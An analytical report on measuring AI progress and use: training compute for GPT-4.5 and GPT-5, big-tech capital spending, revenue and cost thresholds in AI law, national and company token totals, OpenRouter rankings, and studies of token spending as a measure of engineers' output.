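OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had not happened before in the series. But GPT-5 set a record on the ECI. GPT-4.5 is not on Epoch AI's list of record-setters, presumably because an earlier model had already scored at least as high.

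Developers had shifted their effort from pre-training to post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length. Most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From about September 2024, new reasoning methods made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

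Some direct evidence for gains of this kind comes from OpenAI's o1, which was probably the older GPT-4o with added reasoning training that used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answered, rather than from the added training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and a stock of good practice problems, which takes months to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The experiments were expensive, and its total spending on research and development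 compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, an increase of 80%, even though its final training runs shrank.

The ranking of the two models depends on uncertain estimates. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and a run of 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges implies 185 million chip-hours, which is just under $400 million at about $2 an hour and about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation. Mertens and colleagues used an outside compute estimate twenty times as high in their regression. If Epoch AI's ranges are right, that estimate must be too high, because 100,000 of these chips running at full utilisation for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the usual precision. The conclusion of Mertens and colleagues that compute drove most of the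 rise in scores still holds with the lower figure.

Epoch AI has much less evidence for GPT-5, and it argues from what the new methods made possible and what OpenAI had time to do. It calls the ranking very likely but the exact figures uncertain, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. The ranking also depends on counting only the final training run of the model itself. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, adding that model's compute could reverse the order.

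GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

### Capital spending and the ECI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, after their first-quarter results in 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their forecasts for 2026 changed.

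| Forecast for 2026, in billions | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 | $220 | $220 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 | $195–205 | $195–205 |
| Meta | $115–135 | $130–145 | $135–145 |
| Microsoft | $140 or more (estimate) | $175 | $170 |
| Total | $640 or more | $720–745 | $720–740 |

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the year's total slightly higher, at close to $750 billion. The highest ECI score has kept rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, but this steady rate does not show that most of the extra money achieves nothing.

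A year's compute spending cannot measure that year's progress, because the capacity arrives later. Anthropic attributes its present capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, so much of the money that companies spent in 2026 will reach models in 2027 or later. Deliveries also run late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft trimmed its forecast in October because capacity from other companies was late, and that its finance chief told analysts demand still exceeded supply.

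Much of the spending goes on assets that last for decades. Alphabet said in October that 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years, and the rest to servers and networking equipment that generally last six years. Bluewin's *High storage costs are making Amazon's AI expansion even more expensive* reports a similar contrast at Amazon. If a company spends $100 billion in Alphabet's proportions, its buildings last 30 years, and it spreads the cost evenly over the assets' useful lives, it records only about $12 billion in each of the first six years.

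Most of this capacity also does not train leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also need it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and videos. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so adding their rent to cloud companies' capital spending would count the same chips twice.

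Even a perfect figure for training compute would not make the comparison meaningful, because an ECI point has no fixed value in money or usefulness. Test scores tend to follow the logarithm of compute. If the ECI does too, compute that grows by the same percentage every year will add the same number of points every year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending rose by roughly 64% in 2025 and is planned to rise by 77% in 2026. Such growth could be expected to produce a fairly steady rise in the index, but two smooth trends over two years are weak evidence that one drives the other. The ECI can't be used to judge whether the money was well spent.

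### Legal tests in money

California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to identify large developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, but explains that lawmakers prefer thresholds in compute, revenue or expenditure because they are easier to administer and let companies predict whether a rule will apply to them.

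Revenue gives a rough idea of how widely a company's models are used, which training compute does not, since two models trained with the same FLOP may have a thousand users or a billion. It also indicates whether the company can afford to comply with regulation. Because a revenue test applies to the whole company, a developer can't escape it by moving compute from a final training run into experiments or data generation. Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, suggested regulating organisations partly to avoid arguments over which compute counts.

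Revenue depends on sales, so it may miss a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, far faster than its compute bill, and $16.3 billion in six months is already 33 times the yearly threshold. At that size, the test distinguishes Anthropic from a start-up but doesn't show how its models compare with OpenAI's.

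A test based on training cost has a different problem, which is that the models it covers change with the price of compute. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training cost over $100 million at market prices. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. If the price of a FLOP halved, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover an identical model. If a memory shortage raised the price, the bill would cover more models, even though they were no more capable than before.

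A threshold on a company's total research spending would at least have captured the growth in OpenAI's budget between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But it would tend to miss companies that follow the leaders. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost.

### Missing figures for 2026

The most serious gap is the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the budget. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no public estimate of its compute to check the prediction against.

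Company spending totals don't show how much compute goes to any one model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* puts the company's 2025 research and development spending at about $19 billion, but that category normally includes salaries as well as compute. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

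Denain and Wu found that stock-market filings were the best source on compute spending and hoped for more from OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

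## National and company token totals as a measure of AI use

Token totals are a closer measure of AI use than spending on chips, because they count what finished models read and write. Chips can stand idle or train a model that nobody ever runs. The two best-known totals come from Google, which counts tokens across its own products and the interfaces it sells to developers, and from China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy.

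| Date | Google, tokens a month | China, tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | | 100 billion |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| January 2025 | | just over 1 trillion |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | over 30 trillion |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | |
| December 2025 | | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | | over 140 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | |

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, so Google's latest figure comes to about 103 trillion tokens a day. Google's total grew 330-fold in two years, and China's grew 1,400-fold over a slightly longer period.

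Liu Liehong, who heads the Administration, announced most of the Chinese figures. TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, covered his August 2025 briefing, and *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) covered the one in March 2026. Liu regards token use as a key indicator of the AI industry's capacity to create value, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). He argues that tokens can be measured, priced and traded. TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026) reports that a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics has also cited the March total as evidence of AI's commercial progress.

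In November 2026, a popular livestreamer and an Alibaba executive sold 100,000 monthly memberships of an AI office tool in half an hour, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). The memberships were equivalent to about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million each. A sale like this shows that buyers expect some value, but token totals include all tokens, whether or not they produce value.

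### What the totals cover

Zhu's article does not define what the Administration counts. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, tried to work out where the 140 trillion came from and found that traffic on the known cloud platforms fell far short. Then, in April, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, disclosed that its Doubao model alone processed over 120 trillion tokens a day. That would be 86% of the national total, if ByteDance and the Administration count the same things. Yang attributes much of it to AI-generated video, since a single video can take tens of millions of tokens. A popular new video feature at one company could therefore raise the national figure substantially, even if no other company used AI more.

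Estimates of China's average daily token use in June 2026 conflict. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put it at about 500 trillion, nearly four times the December 2025 figure, according to ITHome's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026). The CCID research institute, which belongs to the same ministry, put it at over 175 trillion, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) reports that state television was still using the higher figure in mid-November. The Administration's latest figure appears to be the one for March, which an official blue book repeated in November.

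The Academy must have started from a different base than the Administration, which put the December level at 100 trillion. If 500 trillion is nearly four times the December level, that level was above 125 trillion. This difference explains only a small part of the gap. The CCID figure roughly continues the Administration's series, with growth of 75% since December, while the Academy's implies growth of almost 300%. An analyst who added the 500 trillion to the official series would get a fivefold increase in six months, partly because the sources changed.

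The Administration's figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Its annual total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens averages 58 trillion a day. If daily use rose steadily from 1 trillion to 30 trillion in the first half of the year, it must have averaged about 100 trillion in the second half, but the Administration reports that level only for the end of the year. Perhaps the annual total covers more services, or the Administration revised its earlier counts. The China Telecom Research Institute forecasts 100 quadrillion tokens for 2026 (*China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026*, The Standard, 2026), an average of 274 trillion a day, which falls between the two estimates for June.

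NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reports that the Administration announced in November 2026 that it would improve standards for measuring and billing tokens. This may lead to common definitions.

Google's coverage is somewhat clearer, because it also publishes a narrower series for customers who use its models directly through an application programming interface (API). Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, reported 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. That is about 0.7 quadrillion a month, or 22% of the total for May. Most of the rest presumably comes from Google's own products, such as Search, where Google can add AI answers that users didn't request. ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports that the API rate had reached 32 billion a minute by October 2026, four times the rate a year earlier.

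### What a token total adds together

A token total for text combines four kinds of token. Fresh input is text that a model processes for the first time. Re-read input is text that the model processed in an earlier step, and whose intermediate results the provider stored to avoid computing them again. The other two are the hidden reasoning and the visible answer that follows it.

When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, most of the tokens it reads are ones it has read before. This is because the agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task again at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 10,000 at the tenth, for a total of 55,000, of which 45,000 are re-read. With 20 steps the total is 210,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the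 input.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured the token mix for a coding agent running on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agent attempted five programming tasks, each described in twelve ways and at three settings of reasoning effort. It ran each combination 15 times, for 2,700 runs in total. The output counts include reasoning tokens.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens, low effort | Share of cost, low effort | Share of tokens, maximum effort | Share of cost, maximum effort |
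|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Re-read input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that a fresh input token cost about ten times as much as a re-read one, and an output token about 50 times as much. Output costs more partly because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time.

The same runs show that a token total can rise several-fold with little extra work done. The average run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum effort. The mix also shifted towards cheap re-read tokens, so the number of tokens must have risen more than the cost, roughly sixfold. The tasks were the same, and the agent solved four of the five at least 98% of the time at every setting, so most of the extra tokens produced few extra solutions. Vague instructions had a similar effect. When Smékal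 shortened the task description to a brief user story, spending rose by about 30% with no clear change in the success rate.

Smékal tested one model on a few tasks and notes that the cost shares depend on the provider's prices and on how much input it can reuse. An ordinary chat with a short history involves much less reprocessing. But as users move from chat to agents, text that a model has already processed will make up a growing share of token totals.

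### Separating more tasks from more tokens per task

A token total is a product:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

If people give AI systems 100 tasks in one year and 200 in the next, while the average task grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the token total rises tenfold. It would rise by the same amount if people gave the systems 1,000 tasks of the old size in the second year. Additional data series can distinguish the two cases. Costs in the table are calculated from the price ratios in Smékal's runs, with the price of a re-read token as the unit.

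| Series | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 80 | 1.6 times |
| Tasks | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Fresh input tokens | 60,000 | 120,000 | 2 times |
| Re-read input tokens | 20,000 | 800,000 | 40 times |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 80,000 | 4 times |
| All tokens | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Cost | 1,620,000 | 6,000,000 | 3.7 times |

Measured by the number of tasks, use doubled, and the breakdown by type shows that re-reading accounts for most of the remaining growth in tokens. An analyst with only the total would conclude that use had grown tenfold.

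Counting tasks isn't enough if the kinds of task change. In an interview published as Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering compares asking how to get from Beijing to Shanghai with having an agent book the flights, hotels and meals for a business trip. The second could take 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but it also does more for the user. Some growth in tokens per task is therefore a real gain, but an analyst can recognise it only by counting each kind of completed task separately.

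Zheng prefers to count the AI agents active each day, a measure proposed by Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu. The market research firm IDC estimates that there were 28.6 million active agents worldwide in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026. Re-reading does not affect this count, but an agent is not a consistent unit of work, since a developer can split one job among ten agents, and an agent can be active all day without finishing anything.

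Some of the separate series, such as user counts, already exist. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to the official internet information centre. Dividing the two estimates of daily token use for that month by this number gives 250,000 or 710,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone types or reads. Most of the tokens must come from video, agents, business software and the models' reasoning.

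Google reports that its Gemini app has reached a billion users and that the number of searches is growing faster than at any time in five years. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* adds that queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. These figures show both more use and more text per use, but nobody outside Google can tell how much each contributed to its token total without knowing the number of requests.

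### Computing effort and the load on hardware

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort. It relies mainly on an analysis that found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. If all requests previously used the same number of tokens, moving one in sixteen to such a model would double the total with no additional requests. Google's total roughly doubled between May and June 2025, so a modest change of models could have produced the entire increase. It is uncertain whether it did, because Google doesn't publish the number of requests or the share that goes to reasoning models. Google also doesn't report video, image and audio tokens separately.

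Token totals may be worth tracking as a measure of computing effort, since processing tokens puts a load on chips and power stations whether or not the tokens are useful. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes the Chinese total as a measure of processing activity rather than of users.

Chinese data allow a rough test. Between June 2025 and June 2026, daily tokens rose about sixfold on the CCID figure or seventeenfold on the Academy's. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177%, or about 2.8-fold, over the same year, and that computing facilities were in use 71.4% of the time. Tokens per unit of capacity therefore rose about twofold or sixfold, depending on the token figure. Electricity use by internet data services grew by only a little over 40% in 2026,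 according to Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), though this includes much besides AI.

Tokens and hardware load rose together, but at very different rates. Part of the difference probably comes from re-read tokens, which need little new arithmetic, and part from better software. Zheng's team built Mooncake, a system that uses separate groups of chips to read questions and write answers. According to the state television report, it handles 75% more requests on the same hardware and processes long texts more than five times as fast. A change like this lets the token total rise without new chips.

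A better estimate of load would apply the rule of two FLOP per active parameter only to fresh input and output, leaving out re-read tokens. This would count only about 10% of the tokens in Smékal's low-effort runs. Moving to maximum effort raised the token total roughly sixfold but would raise the arithmetic about three and a half times. An electricity planner who relied on the token total would overestimate the increase by more than 80%.

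### OpenRouter as a comparison between countries

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 400 models from many companies through a single interface. It publishes how many tokens each model processes, and Chinese media use these figures to compare countries. Xinhua reports that Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones for 13 consecutive weeks up to 26 July 2026, and that the five most used models were all Chinese.

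The platform handles a small part of the world's traffic. Yang reports 27 trillion tokens for the week ending 5 April, or 3.9 trillion a day, which is about 4% of what Google alone processed in May. That total excludes people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao through the companies' own apps, and firms that buy access directly from a developer. A firm that has settled on one developer's models has little reason to pay for a service whose main attraction is switching between developers.

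OpenRouter's customers are therefore likely to be developers who compare models and care about price. Yang considers price the main reason Chinese models succeed there. The platform's traffic is also unusual in that programming makes up more than half of it and automated agents generate more than half of all output. Because agents re-read so much, a model used for long, repetitive jobs processes many more tokens per customer than one used to answer short questions.

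These rankings count tokens by the home country of the company that made the model, not the user's. An American firm that runs a Chinese model therefore adds to China's total, even though the use and any benefit from it are American. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, says Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies".

The comparison is incomplete even as a ranking of models. In the week that Yang describes, Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion tokens and American models for 3.03 trillion. The other 11 trillion, or 41% of the total, were assigned to neither country, perhaps because the national figures include only the most popular models. American models would have led if they had processed just over 90% of that remainder. This is unlikely, but the true Chinese lead could be much smaller than four to one.

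The lead also seems to have been interrupted. Yang counted five consecutive weeks up to 5 April, but Xinhua's 13-week run must have begun in late April. If both used the same method, American models must have been level or ahead for at least one week in between.

OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that Chinese models have become competitive for price-sensitive programming work. Comparing how much AI each country uses would require data on where users are located, the traffic that model developers sell directly, and the tokens that companies process on their own servers. Many Chinese firms now run open models this way, and no public ranking includes that usage.

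## Token use as a measure of employees' output

A company can see how many tokens each employee uses because its supplier bills for them. By early 2026, some executives were treating heavy use as a sign of good work. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

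An employee at Meta built a leaderboard on the company's intranet called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The employees used over 60 trillion tokens in total in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost $1.4 million.

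Some employees used AI just to raise their token counts. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some left AI agents running for hours to do this. Engineers at several companies described similar habits to the newsletter writer Gergely, in *The Pulse*. One Microsoft engineer asked an AI system questions that the documentation already answered, and had it prototype features that the engineer never meant to build. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, and some met it by asking AI for projects unrelated to their jobs. These accounts are anonymous, and they don't establish how much of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was waste.

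The leaderboard disappeared within two days of the first press report, and accounts of the reason differ. A notice on the page said that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told *Fortune* that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Gergely writes that Meta removed it after a backlash on social media, and suggests that managers had noticed the waste. The removal doesn't show that Meta had stopped valuing token counts, since it also had an official dashboard for software engineers. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted the extra use because it produced examples for training its next coding model, in which case Meta wasn't using tokens as a proxy for output.

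*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a June news report that Meta planned to limit employees' token spending. By September, Meta had told engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact, according to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites an October report that Amazon had shut down its own usage leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how well teams use AI. Amazon now asks its teams to measure long-term outcomes.

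Goodhart's law predicts that employees will pad their token use when it is rewarded. But removing the reward would make token counts a good measure only if they track output when nobody is competing.

### Token spending at JetBrains

Agarwal and colleagues tested this at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools and had set no target for token use. They followed 404 engineers for five weeks between June and August 2026 and compared the tokens each engineer used per week with the number of commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program's code.

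In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). Engineers who used twice as many tokens as other engineers made about 8% more commits.

Token use varied widely between weeks with similar output. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th, depending on the group.

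Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use. This figure is somewhat inflated, because a model that fits a separate level for each of 404 people, with fewer than five weeks of data per person, also fits some chance variation. Still, engineers' ranks by token use were fairly stable over the five weeks. Four measures of activity, including commits and lines changed, predicted 38% of the differences in token use between engineers whose data was not used to fit the model, but only 13% of the week-to-week changes in an engineer's use.

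Delayed output and poor measurement don't explain the weak relation well. The daily link between tokens and commits was strongest on the same day and had vanished after about four working days, so output doesn't seem to arrive long after the tokens that helped produce it. Commits may be a poor measure of work, but even after a correction using lines changed, a week with twice the usual commits went with about 40% more tokens instead of 20%, which is still far from double.

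Much of the spending may have gone on work that never became a commit. The researchers estimate that up to two fifths of tokens did not vary with weekly commits. Only 4% fell in weeks with no commits, so the share of spending unrelated to output could be much lower. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using the coding agents for work other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often data analysis, brainstorming and research. They also reported saving a median of 10 hours a week. Such reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier randomised trial, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

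A new model also became available in the fourth week of the study. In weeks when employees used only that model, token counts were about 45% higher for the same number of commits. A manager who compared July with August could have mistaken the effect of the new model for harder work.

The study covers one company for a short time, and commit counts don't measure code quality, review or design. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so some of the recorded use may have been testing. Another 178 engineers had no recorded agent use and were not in the comparison. They had made a median of 65 commits in the seven weeks before the comparison began, against 52 for the agent users, although the difference could be due to chance.

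### How much more output goes with more spending

Studies that cover very different ranges of spending can be compared by their elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in spending:

elasticity = ln(output ratio) ÷ ln(spending ratio)

If the elasticity is e, output is 2^e times as high when spending doubles. An elasticity of 1 would mean that output doubles too.

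Agarwal and colleagues compare their result with two others, one of them from the software analytics firm Jellyfish. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) matches token spending to merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) for 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. From its data, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ten times the spending goes with about 40% more output. Jellyfish's published averages imply a smaller increase for each tenfold rise in spending. The fifth of developers who spent the most averaged $1,822 in tokens and 23 merged pull requests each, while the fifth who spent the least averaged about $3 and 11 pull requests.

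The other comparison, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level, while monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code had risen about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. He, Agarwal and colleagues infer that ten times the spending was associated with at most 76% more output.

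But those two increases cover different periods. The spending figures start in July 2025, and from then until April 2026 pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold. Using the same months for both lowers the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.18.

| Comparison | Elasticity | Extra output with twice the spending | Extra output with ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, same engineer in different weeks | 0.13 | 10% | 35% |
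| JetBrains, different engineers | 0.11 | 8% | 30% |
| Jellyfish, as Agarwal and colleagues calculate it | 0.15 | 11% | 40% |
| Jellyfish, highest and lowest fifths | 0.12 | 8% | 30% |
| He and colleagues, different periods | 0.25 | 19% | 76% |
| He and colleagues, same months | 0.18 | 13% | 50% |

Even the corrected figure for the company with the mandate is uncertain, because its spending data leave out Cursor, an older coding tool that the company retired in February 2026. Some of the 20-fold rise therefore came from engineers switching from Cursor to a tool whose cost was recorded. If the average developer had also used $40 worth of Cursor in July 2025, total spending would have risen about tenfold and the elasticity would be 0.23, so the words "at most" are too strong.

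None of these figures shows what would happen if a company made its engineers use more tokens. At JetBrains, a busy week could lead an engineer to use more tokens, rather than the other way round. Heavy users in Jellyfish's data may have been more productive to begin with. In a study by He and colleagues at their own company, early adopters of AI tools already produced far more pull requests than their coworkers before adopting them. Models, prices and working methods also changed during the mandate.

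Tokens used to meet a target may also affect output differently from tokens that people choose to use. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight to climb a leaderboard uses more tokens without producing more, which would make the effect of a target smaller than the JetBrains figure. The effect could be larger if a target pushes reluctant engineers to learn a useful tool. A company could test this by setting token targets for randomly chosen teams and measuring the results of their work separately from their token use.

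Heavy token use can be worth the money even if the elasticity is low. Jellyfish warns that the token cost of a merged pull request rises from $0.28 among the lightest users to $89.32 among the heaviest, but these figures leave out salaries. If an engineer costs an employer $50,000 a quarter, the total cost of a pull request, including tokens, is about $4,500 for the lightest users and $2,300 for the heaviest. Heavy use would save money if the tokens caused the difference and the heaviest users' pull requests were worth as much as the lightest users'.

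### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is closer than a token to what a company wants, but it is still a proxy. The company with the mandate made merged pull requests a target, so He and colleagues checked whether engineers had just split their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall. Throughput barely changed when the mandate was announced, but rose after each developer began to use AI. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

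The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output of pull requests by about 46%, much less than the rise to 2.09 times the baseline. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average effect of adoption at 14–18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

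Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts, in which developers undo a change, did not become more common. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A merged pull request in 2026 had usually passed a different check from one in 2024, so the count no longer measured quite the same thing, even though engineers had not obviously gamed it.

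Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

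| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each measure in this table is closer to a finished product than the one above it, and each rises less. Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions developers package for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since AI speeds up writing code but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to ship. Their model fits the figures if AI output is a poor substitute for that human effort.

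However, a 30% rise in releases could understate the growth in useful work if developers put more features into each one. The data on apps make this explanation less convincing. New apps became more common in three of four large online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The share of apps that failed to find even a modest audience grew. These apps may be worse, or users may need longer to discover them. The study also does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which many of the engineers on token leaderboards work on.

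### Simulated employees who maximise tokens

Xu and colleagues used a simulation to try to isolate the effect of making token use a target. One language model played an employee who supervised a second model, which did the work. They told some simulated employees to maximise interaction and be hard to satisfy, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost and then stop.

On a set of software repairs, the two groups succeeded almost equally often, in 48.8% and 48.2% of attempts, but the token maximisers used 21,100 tokens per attempt and the others 9,400. The gap was smaller on a test of short programs, where the averages were 5,400 and 4,700 tokens. It grew when both groups could save and reuse lessons from earlier tasks. The token maximisers then used 262,700 tokens per attempt and solved 55.8% of tasks, while the others used 91,500 and solved 63.0%.

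Two repairs to the same software library show that extra tokens can be wasted or useful. In one, both first attempts were correct, but the token maximiser kept asking for tests and documentation and used 33,602 tokens, while the employee who stopped used 7,696. In the other, both first attempts were wrong. The token maximiser exposed the fault by asking whether older programs would still work, while the other employee accepted the faulty repair. On the hardest repairs overall, token maximisers succeeded 39.8% of the time and the others 25.0%, although this comparison covers only five tasks.

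Xu and colleagues also simulated two firms that repeatedly replaced their lowest-ranked employees. The firm that ranked people by tokens lost $13,242, while the firm that ranked them by correct work per dollar made $2,605. These figures depend on assumed values for each task, a wage of $80 an hour and supervision time that the researchers estimated rather than measured.

The simulation is weak evidence about real employees because Xu and colleagues instructed the models to keep asking for more work regardless of need, which a leaderboard might or might not cause people to do. The main results show the effects of this behaviour, but not how many people would adopt it to rank highly. A person who wants to rank highly also has deadlines and colleagues, and may worry about being caught wasting money. When Xu and colleagues gave the models only the goal, without telling them when to continue or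 stop, success did not change and the efficiency gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Token counts as a sign of adoption

Token counts are a more plausible measure of whether employees have started using AI than of their output. Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a leaderboard in 2025, when most of its developers were still experimenting with the tools. Its head of engineering told Gergely that he wanted to learn what the heaviest users were doing. He checked in with them personally, which made inflated token use harder to hide. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a usage dashboard to discourage competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps, which has exposed runaway agents and faults in the company's systems.

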